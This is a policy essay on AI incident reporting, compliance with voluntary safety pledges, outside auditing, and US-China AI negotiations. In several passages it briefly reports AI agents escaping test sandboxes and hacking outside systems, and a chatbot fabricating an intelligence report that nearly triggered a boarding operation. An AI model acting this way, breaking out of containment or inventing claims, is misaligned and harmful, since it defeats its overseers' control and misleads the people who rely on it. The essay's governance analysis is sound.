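Contact points could receive so many notices that officials stop reading them. California's emergency office made a similar argument when it told Mission Local that the law should not cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 21 per million. At that rate, ten developers each conducting a million similar runs a year would produce roughly 213 incidents, or four a week, which a small office could handle. The true rate could be very different, because all three incidents stemmed from one set-up error. A rule that also covered failed attempts would produce far more notices.

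Failure to report incidents is probably the bigger danger. OpenAI disclosed its incident voluntarily and then faced an investigation by California's attorney general, which a company that said nothing would have avoided. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how many such incidents developers have kept to themselves. The OECD's public incident monitor can't reveal them, because it relies on news reports and so contains only incidents that are already public.

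Governments have the same temptation. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source. Other countries can measure radiation, but an AI agent may leave no evidence that its victim notices, so a state that stays silent about an AI incident is less likely to get caught.

Regulators could reduce the fear of blame by treating a prompt report as a reason for leniency. Since the 1970s, the US government has waived penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and an AI version would need similar exceptions, or a careless developer could escape consequences by reporting quickly. The clause should also ask developers to monitor tests as they run, because otherwise they will miss incidents they should report.

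Intelligence agencies would study every notice they received. Even a short one may show that a rival has an unreleased model and roughly what it can do, and follow-up questions could be used to seek more information. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required technology companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and American agencies have kept some flaws secret for their own use. Each side therefore has reason to expect the other to exploit technical details. Shorter notices would reveal less, but they would also be less useful to defenders.

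A state could also use the channel to lie, by describing a deliberate attack as a runaway test. The receiving government would have to compare the notice with its own evidence, and might reasonably ask for the developer's logs before accepting the explanation.

Some incidents will have no state to report them. The nuclear convention assumes that an accident happens at a known place, under a known government. But a criminal can run an open-weight model on rented computers in several countries, and the model's developer may never learn of it. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach abilities comparable to those its agents showed in July. In such cases, the victim's government can only share what it knows and ask others to search for the same traces, and perhaps nobody will recognise them.

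## Whether companies keep voluntary pledges, and how to check

A government can warn others about an incident only if someone reports it, and most of the release limits described earlier also depend on developers doing what they promised. Since 2023, companies have signed four major sets of safety pledges. They have often kept the promises that anyone can check, such as publishing a document, though sometimes late. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has kept a promise about what it does internally.

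### The four pledges

In July 2023, seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to have staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming). They also agreed to publish a report on every significant new model, reward outsiders who found weaknesses, and restrict unreleased model weights to staff who needed them. Other commitments were much vaguer, such as a promise to "work toward" sharing information about risks. Nine more companies signed later, the last being Apple in July 2024.

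Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than "the current industry frontier". If "current" meant at the time of each release, a company that always trailed the leader would never have had to test a model. Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that in September 2023 the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

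Sixteen companies made more demanding promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable without safeguards. If safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies had since joined, including the chip designer Nvidia and the start-up Magic.

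Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed at Seoul. In December 2024 it joined 16 others, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, in signing the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Each company promised to put a named leader in charge of AI safety, red-team its models before releasing or updating them, protect its data and infrastructure, and tell the public about its models' limitations. The signatories also promised "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", a subject the Seoul text does not mention, but they set no deadlines for any of this.

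Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found the Chinese and Seoul texts very similar on red-teaming and transparency. The main difference is that the Seoul companies promised to stop at a red line, while the Chinese companies promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines" without saying what they would do if they reached one. But the Chinese promises may matter more in China than their wording suggests, because a government ministry guides the alliance. Singer notes that the alliance's earlier recommendations became the basis for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

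The newest pledge is the accord that President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four "layers". Each company will:

- run internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent models from hacking other systems
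- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all this and receive the auditors' reports

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and accepted that laws might eventually follow. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and a White House task force added some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, the companies will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls.

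The dates make the accord much easier to check, but a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against, and Stan notes that the accord sets no date for finishing an audit. The wording on board oversight is also weaker, since each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by 31 January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

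### What the compliance studies found

Wang and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of whether companies kept the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then scored all 16 companies, giving a point only when documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

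The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), and Apple lowest, with four (13 percent). The six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company can score low without having broken its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Some signatories hardly develop models, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. A high score may also reflect what a company was doing anyway, rather than any effect of the pledge. OpenAI, for example, was using outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before the White House asked for the pledge.

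The same problem affects the 2026 accord. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the signatories already had several of the accord's measures in place. A company that reports in January that it has an internal safety team may just be describing the team it already had in August.

For the Seoul commitments, METR's count from December 2025 shows how compliance falls as the promise gets harder:

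| What the company had done | Companies, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | 12 |
| Also set capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment | 8 |
| Also set conditions for halting development | 6 |

The six were Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ten months after the deadline, eight companies had no framework on METR's list, including IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu. The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as estimates of risk, so a framework without capability thresholds may still comply. A framework with no conditions for stopping is harder to excuse, since that was the central promise.

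These figures will become less informative about voluntary pledges. Since January 2026, California's law has required the largest developers to publish a framework, so a company that publishes one now may simply be obeying the law.

Graded comparisons cover a wider range of conduct. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, published grades that outside experts had given to eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, received a D or D-. These grades measure general safety practices, not whether a company kept a particular promise. They may also be unfair to Chinese developers, because those companies must give their regulator safety assessments that the public never sees.

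The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, measures only what companies disclose. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers also changed the questions and the mix of companies. IBM scored highest, with 95, but it had no framework on METR's list and scored zero for weight security in Wang and colleagues' study. A company can disclose a lot about how it built a model without saying when it would stop, so checking each promise is more informative than relying on a single grade.

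### Missed and weakened promises

Several companies have missed fairly clear promises. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given the British institute this access. xAI published a draft framework in time for the French summit and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied.

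In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team studying how to control highly capable AI. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team had never received anything close to this, and OpenAI disbanded it that May. Although the pledge gave a precise number, outsiders could not measure how much computing power the team was getting, so they learned of the shortfall only when people who knew about it talked to a reporter.

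Companies have also changed promises before they had to act on them. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026, *Time* reported, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Executives argued that stopping would achieve little while competitors continued.

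Neither change clearly broke the Seoul commitments, because the companies explained their reasons in public. Both companies were worried about what rivals would do, which is a good argument for a shared guideline. A guideline could also make it harder to weaken a policy quietly, for instance by asking companies to give 60 days' notice and not to apply the change to any model they are already testing.

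| Kind of promise | Example | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Public act with a date | Publish a framework by February 2025 | 12 of 20 had done so by December 2025 |
| Public act tied to an event | Report on each significant new model | Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came weeks after release |
| Precise but private | A fifth of OpenAI's secured computing power | Reportedly missed; outsiders could not measure it |
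| General and private | Protect unreleased weights | Public evidence for 17 percent of what Wang and colleagues looked for |
| Conditional | Do not deploy if risks stay above a threshold | Each company sets the threshold and judges the result |

Companies have the best record on pledges to do something visible by a set date, although the comparison is not quite fair. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for unpublished work, and publishing a framework is much easier than protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence agency. The record is therefore stronger evidence that such pledges are easier to check than that companies try harder to keep them.

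Drafters can make a pledge about a company's private conduct easier to check by adding a step that outsiders can see. For example, a company that promises to protect its model weights could also promise to have an outside firm test that protection by 1 June, and to publish the firm's name, the standard it used and whether the company passed. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that each commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies report on every commitment after six months, and that drafters write separate commitments for companies that do different things.

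### How outsiders could check

Five methods are available, and they need very different amounts of access:

| Method | What it can detect | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Missing policies, and changes from one year to the next | Only what the company chooses to publish |
| Outside audits | Controls that exist on paper but don't work | Activity logs, staff and internal systems |
| Tests by national institutes | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | The model before release, with and without its safeguards |
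| Peer review between states | Governments that have not done what they agreed to do | Officials, documents and usually a visit |
| Whistleblowers | Ignored warnings and deliberate concealment | A safe channel and legal protection |

Checking pledges through self-reports takes the fewest resources. The OECD launched its reporting framework for the Hiroshima code in February 2025 with the support of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to MLex. Companies all answer the same questions on subjects such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare companies and notice when one avoids a subject.

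The OECD does not verify the answers, however. A company can truthfully describe a policy of testing models before release without mentioning that it skipped the tests twice last year. The framework would be more useful if it asked for numbers as well as descriptions, such as how many models a company released and how many of those it finished testing before release. A company would then have to lie to hide a missed test, which is riskier because many countries penalise companies for misleading customers or investors.

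An auditor can check the evidence behind a company's answers. But under the 2026 accord, auditors assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", so a company could pass with controls it designed to do little. For example, an auditor might confirm that a filter blocks everything the company designed it to block, even if the design ignores half of the ways to misuse the model. The minimum standards due in January could solve this problem, but only if the companies agree on common ones.

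The company also chooses and pays its auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues for rules that would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and would probably gain from such rules, but the concern is reasonable. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, despite its auditor having approved its accounts, the United States created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. A guideline could start with less by asking companies to name their auditors, disclose what else they pay them for and publish a summary of the auditors' findings.

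Auditors also need a method that can find serious failures, which are rare. Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, described in the previous section, found three incidents. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 2 percent chance of seeing any of them. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would have needed to read about 89,000 runs.

Testing the company's detection system makes more sense. The auditor could secretly stage 20 harmless incidents, for example by having a test program try to reach a forbidden server, and see how many the company notices. If it notices all 20, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that the system catches at least 86 percent of similar incidents. The auditor would need permission to work inside the company's systems, and the result would be little evidence of how well the system catches kinds of incident that nobody thought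 to stage.

National institutes can examine the model itself. They can often test a released model's safeguards through an ordinary customer account, without the developer's help, but they need the developer's cooperation to test a model before release. The delays after Bletchley showed that a promise of "access" is too vague. A guideline should specify how many days before release the institute gets the model, and whether it also gets a version without safeguards.

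An institute also needs to know that the public is getting the model it tested. The developer could give the institute a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. An auditor could later calculate the fingerprint of the model in use and compare the two. This would not reveal the weights to the institute. The fingerprint does not cover filters and other software around the model, so the developer would also need to report changes to those.

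Access can also depend on who is in government. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which included reporting duties for developers, on his first day back in office, then created a voluntary review 17 months later. Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the companies' 2023 commitments in the meantime. Those non-binding commitments therefore remained in place after the binding order ended, though no official was checking them.

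The Financial Action Task Force is probably the best precedent for the promises that governments make, such as staffing a contact point for incident warnings. The G7 set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and both the United States and China are members. Its recommendations are not legally binding. Officials from other countries review each member's laws, visit the country, and publish ratings of its rules and how well they work in practice. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public list, which makes banks and investors more cautious. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

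An AI version would at first lack this financial pressure, though governments could favour suppliers from countries with good reviews. Reviewers could check whether a country's institute had tested the models it was supposed to test, or run a drill to see whether its contact point answered at night. But they could not determine what had happened inside a particular company. They might also be lenient with allies, and rival governments distrust each other's inspectors.

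Some failures become known only because an employee speaks up. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the White House accord, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor who checked only whether the controls were running might never have learned of those warnings.

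Employees who report broken pledges take a considerable risk. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after *Vox* revealed it. Whistleblowers can be mistaken or have a grudge, so whoever receives a complaint needs the expertise to investigate it.

Whistleblower laws often cover only reports of illegal conduct, and breaking a voluntary promise is usually legal, so employees who report a broken promise may not be protected. California's law partly solves this by protecting employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, whether or not the company has broken a law. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for such reports. A guideline could extend some of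 this protection to staff elsewhere by asking companies to promise not to use confidentiality agreements against anyone who tells a national institute about a broken commitment. Companies could publish the relevant clause of their employment contracts so that outsiders could check this promise without seeing anything secret.

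## Why the United States and China struggle to agree

American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, so most commitments worth verifying depend on those two governments. Since May 2024 they have agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to warn each other of incidents, but they have not agreed on anything a developer should do before releasing a model.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

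Presidents Biden and Xi decided in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. By the American account, the US side raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side protested against American restrictions on its AI industry and said the United Nations should be the main forum for global rules. The two sides did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

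Talks resumed under President Trump. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US trade representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng for eight hours in New York, according to the Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive, and Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). Four days later, as Xi's state visit to Washington began, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

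The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
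| Warning channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The differences between the two governments are small, but they show how hard it would be to publish one text. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, yet the Chinese government did not use it. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) adds that the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

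Plans for November stayed vague. On 8 October, a reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and who would attend, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said to ask the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave a fuller agenda. People involved on the Chinese side told it that there had been too little time in September to settle specifics. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* suggests three aims for November: a common grading of risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for China and other countries in the discussion. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)), which would have brought the talks close to the subject of a deployment guideline.

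Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

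As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue session due in November took place, and no outcome has been published. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for November. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the session. Either way, other countries have no list of participants, no agreed definition of a serious incident and no testing practice to copy into a guideline.

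### Fear of losing a lead

Many American officials see AI as a race their country must win. Bessent told the *Wall Street Journal* in April that it would be "game over" if the United States lost, according to *MAD problem*, an article on the two countries' distrust. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that China knows it is behind on foundation models and the hardware to run them, and so gains if others slow down while it speeds up.

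Chinese officials have a similar fear. Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control quoted in *MAD problem*, says that Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a technologically superior partner. They remember the "unequal treaties" foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century, and worry that a new deal could lock their country into second place. Each government can therefore see the same promise as favoring the other.

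Some analysts reject the idea of a race. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, disputes the common claim that China would press ahead if America slowed down. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the race story misrepresents China's priorities. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues instead that the United States cannot keep computing power from China forever, and that each tenfold increase in computing power brings much less than a tenfold gain in performance. Even a country that is ahead should therefore expect to have a capable rival.

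These arguments may not persuade a government that thinks a short lead could be decisive. But a guideline on misuse would shorten that lead much less than a pause in development would. Suppose American developers test each model for 20 business days before release, as the EU code suggests, and Chinese developers don't. If Chinese models are four to seven months behind, which is the British institute's estimate for open-weight models' cyber abilities, the Americans lose about a month of their lead. If both sides test for 20 business days, the gap stays the same.

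### Chips and distillation

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence, and that they had ordered few while China built its own industry. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American approach to China undermines progress towards a global safety framework.

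The two governments also disagree about distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Reuters reported in November that during talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

Neither dispute has stopped the dialogue. The New York talks went ahead twelve days after the distillation accusation, and Huxiu reports that Greer kept chip controls off the agenda. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thinks the two governments may prefer to build trust on easier subjects such as farm trade.

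The disputes could still affect a guideline's details. If Chinese developers had to report how much compute they used in training, American officials could use the figures to work out how many restricted chips they had. Checks on customers' identities are a sensible safeguard against hackers, but they also help American companies find and block Chinese competitors that distil their models, so Beijing might reasonably suspect that a safety clause had a commercial purpose. Drafters could reduce both problems by letting developers report only that a model is above a compute threshold, and by limiting identity checks to advanced cyber and biological work.

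### China's reliance on open-weight models

Leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, while the strongest American models are closed. A limit on open-weight release would therefore mainly affect Chinese companies, even if it applied to everyone.

Those companies have a lot to lose. Huxiu cites figures from OpenRouter, a platform where software developers choose among many companies' models. In September 2025 American models handled 76 percent of its traffic. A year later Chinese models were processing 61.2 trillion tokens a week, about three times as much as American ones. Large customers often buy directly from the companies that make the models, so OpenRouter's figures overstate China's share of the market, perhaps by a lot. Still, the heavy use of Chinese models may help explain why Beijing would resist a rule that took them away from foreign users, especially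 while Chinese companies have trouble getting chips to run large services themselves.

China also has reasons to accept some conditions. Someone misusing a Chinese open-weight model could harm Chinese companies and hospitals, and the Chinese government endorsed the call for strong safeguards on open-source models at the APEC forum in Chengdu. The Shanghai framework described earlier would have developers suspend deployment once a model crosses a red line, whatever form the release takes. Beijing would more easily accept a clause calling for tests and a short delay before publication than a presumption against open weights. But the delay would achieve little if developers could publish the weights regardless of the test results, so a compromise on this clause would probably reduce safety more than a compromise on any other.

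### Different meanings of "safety"

When Chinese officials speak of AI safety (*anquan*), they may mean protection from cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, or threats to social order. Yuyuan Tantian treats definitions as the starting point for the dialogue, including which kinds of model behaviour would count as a serious loss of control. It lists deepfakes that damage public trust alongside models that threaten public safety. An American negotiator could accept most of this but worry that "public trust" meant trust in the Communist Party.

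American usage has changed too. The Biden administration often discussed safety together with bias and civil rights, while the Trump administration focuses on national security and has renamed the technology.

Negotiators can describe the events they want to prevent without agreeing on what "safety" means. Examples include a model breaking into another country's computers or giving a novice working instructions for making a pathogen. Each government can then explain at home why preventing those events counts as safety. This approach works badly for harms that depend on what people say or believe, which is another reason to leave political content out.

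### Military and intelligence secrets

Each government also uses AI in ways it won't discuss. According to Huxiu, CNN reported on 18 September that an American special operations analyst had used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report, found it baseless and stopped the operation. The Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

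The evidence that the near miss led to the warning channel is weak. Huxiu suggests it did, because the New York talks began two days after CNN's story, but Bessent had already been working on the proposal, and neither government has linked the two. If CNN's sources are right, though, the case shows how an ordinary chatbot error could have started a confrontation at sea, and why the government responsible would not have reported it.

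Secrecy affects civilian cooperation too. According to *MAD problem*, some people in China fear that American requests to share safety data are a trick to obtain technical secrets. American officials worry that Chinese experts could obtain such secrets if given access to American tests. The two countries are more likely to agree on a guideline that leaves out military and intelligence systems and calls for summaries of civilian test results, but such a guideline would not have addressed the cargo ship.

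### Where to negotiate

The two governments also disagree about who should write the rules. In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the UN should play the central role and that China would also keep talking to Washington. The Trump administration opposes new international bodies.

Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, expects American hostility to increase China's influence within international organisations but perhaps reduce the influence of the organisations themselves. Their texts would then matter less, so direct talks remain necessary.

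The procedure used in September may be the most practical way around this. Each government issued its own document in its own vocabulary, with nearly the same content, without creating a new institution. Each could publish a short list of release practices in the same way, and the G20 or a UN meeting could later note that the two lists match. But smaller countries would have had no part in writing the lists, and China has repeatedly told them that they should have a say.

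Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation with China might be slow and that California could try out arrangements first. California can exchange information about its reporting rules with Chinese regulators, but it can't make commitments on American national security.

### Doubt that anyone can check

NIPP argues that both governments are wrong to treat AI like a class of weapons. Inspectors can count missiles and compare the total with an agreed limit. But AI is a general-purpose technology, and NIPP sees the real contest as one over computing power, chip factories and talent, where inspectors could not verify compliance with a simple count.

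A strong argument against a cap on ability is that a developer could train a forbidden model in a data centre that looks like any other, and copy the result in minutes. Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown that is "lawful, verifiable, effective", as quoted by the Center for American Progress, an American think tank. Nobody has yet shown that such a slowdown would work between rivals.

The argument is much weaker against promises about actions that outsiders can see, such as publishing a test summary before a release. Outsiders can also examine open-weight models directly, so China's preference for open weights makes its developers' released models easier to check than American ones. It does not reveal what those developers keep private.

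### A small game

Some of these obstacles matter more for one clause than for another, and a simple game helps to sort them. In the game, the United States and China each decide whether to keep or break a clause without seeing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented and represent how good each outcome is for a government.

| | China keeps | China breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps** | 4 each | US 0, China 3 |
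| **US breaks** | US 3, China 0 | 2 each |

Both do best if both keep the clause. But a government that keeps it alone gets the worst result, so it has to estimate the chance, *p*, that the other side will keep it:

expected value of keeping = 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

expected value of breaking = 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Keeping the clause is at least as good as breaking it when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3, where p is the probability that the other government keeps it. Neither government wants to cheat a partner that keeps its word, since keeping the clause is then worth 4 and breaking it 3. Each breaks the clause only out of fear that the other will. A non-binding text can help, because public statements, regular meetings and published tests can all raise p.

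Now suppose that breaking the clause alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the breaker gains a military advantage. The value of breaking becomes 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p. Keeping the clause would be at least as good only if p were 2 or more, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Even a government certain that the other would comply would get 5 by breaking the clause and 4 by keeping it. More trust therefore doesn't help, and a text without inspections or penalties gives neither side a reason to comply.

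The required chance also depends on the payoff to a country that keeps the clause alone. If that payoff is 1 instead of 0, with the other numbers as in the table, the required chance falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If it is 2 or more, keeping the clause is at least as good as breaking it, whatever the other side does. Screening DNA orders, for example, makes a country safer even when its rival does not screen.

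| Clause | What a lone breaker gains | Can a non-binding text support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Screen DNA orders; protect model weights from theft | Small savings | Yes, with almost no trust |
| Warn of civilian incidents | Avoids embarrassment | Yes, if the two exchange a few warnings early on |
| Test for cyber and biological misuse before release | A few weeks | Yes, if both publish that they did it |
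| Withhold the weights of dangerous models | Customers and influence abroad | Only for dangers that both governments fear |
| Pause or cap the training of stronger models | Possibly a decisive lead | No, without verification |
| Limit state hacking or military AI | Secret intelligence, or an advantage in war | No, beyond a general statement |

Which group a measure falls into depends on how each government sees the payoffs. Officials who believe any delay could lose the race would group pre-release testing with a pause.

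Real governments also deal with each other repeatedly, which can give them reason to keep some clauses with a payoff of 5. Suppose that if both keep a clause for ten years, each gets 4 a year, or 40 in all. A government that secretly breaks it from the start gets 5 a year until the other finds out, and then both get 2 a year. Over the ten years, the cheat gets 38 if detection takes six years, but 41 if it takes seven. (A government that knew when the arrangement would end could still gain by breaking it shortly before.) Early detection can therefore replace some trust. It won't reassure anyone who agrees with Bessent that losing means "game over", because then there are no later rounds in which to punish a breach.

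### Where the two sides already overlap

The two countries' written policies have more in common than their talks suggest. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared more than 40 government and company documents in their original languages. It found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including concern about algorithmic transparency and system reliability, and support for involving many groups in governance.

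Overlap between American and Chinese documents is only a rough guide to what the two governments would sign. Both can easily favour reliability without agreeing on how reliable a system has to be. The comparison is most useful for choosing an agenda, since a meeting that begins with system failures is less likely to stall than one that begins with open weights or political content.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines whether joint research would advance dangerous abilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It identifies research on shared protocols and ways to verify promises as suitable. For example, experts could agree on how to document a safety test without showing each other the questions. Joint work on a difficult hacking test would be riskier on all three counts, because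 the partners would learn how to build better attacks and where the other's models were weak.

This fits Bessent's stated hope of exchanging good practice on testing. It also partly addresses the verification problem, because researchers from the two countries can study how to check a promise before either government makes it.

Scientists have agreed on more than officials have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, since October 2023. Participants proposed red lines in Beijing in 2024, and in Venice that September they called for states to prepare together for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they warned about models that deceive their developers and asked for red lines that outsiders could verify.

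The Singapore Consensus is broader and less political. More than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China, met in Singapore in April 2025 to identify priorities for safety research, and a 2026 version followed. The 2025 text divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. The participants also looked for areas where competitors benefit from sharing, as rival aircraft makers do when they all learn from a crash.

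None of these scientists can commit a government or a company, but they have produced wording that both Chinese and American experts accept, and some of them advise their governments. Yuyuan Tantian interviewed people involved in such unofficial dialogues and found them more optimistic about cooperation than a few months earlier.

### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

The nearest precedent for a voluntary promise between these two governments is about hacking. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi each said their government would not conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also set up regular ministerial talks on cybercrime and a hotline.

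The promise was narrow and left out ordinary spying, such as the theft of records on about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office, which American officials had discovered that year and blamed on China. It required the United States to change very little, because American agencies said they did not steal secrets for the benefit of particular companies. China gave up more, but it did so while the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from hacking.

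The early evidence on compliance is mixed. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that hackers linked to China tried to enter an American company's network the day after the announcement, and that several more attempts on technology and pharmaceutical companies followed over the next three weeks. In June 2016 another firm, FireEye, reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years.

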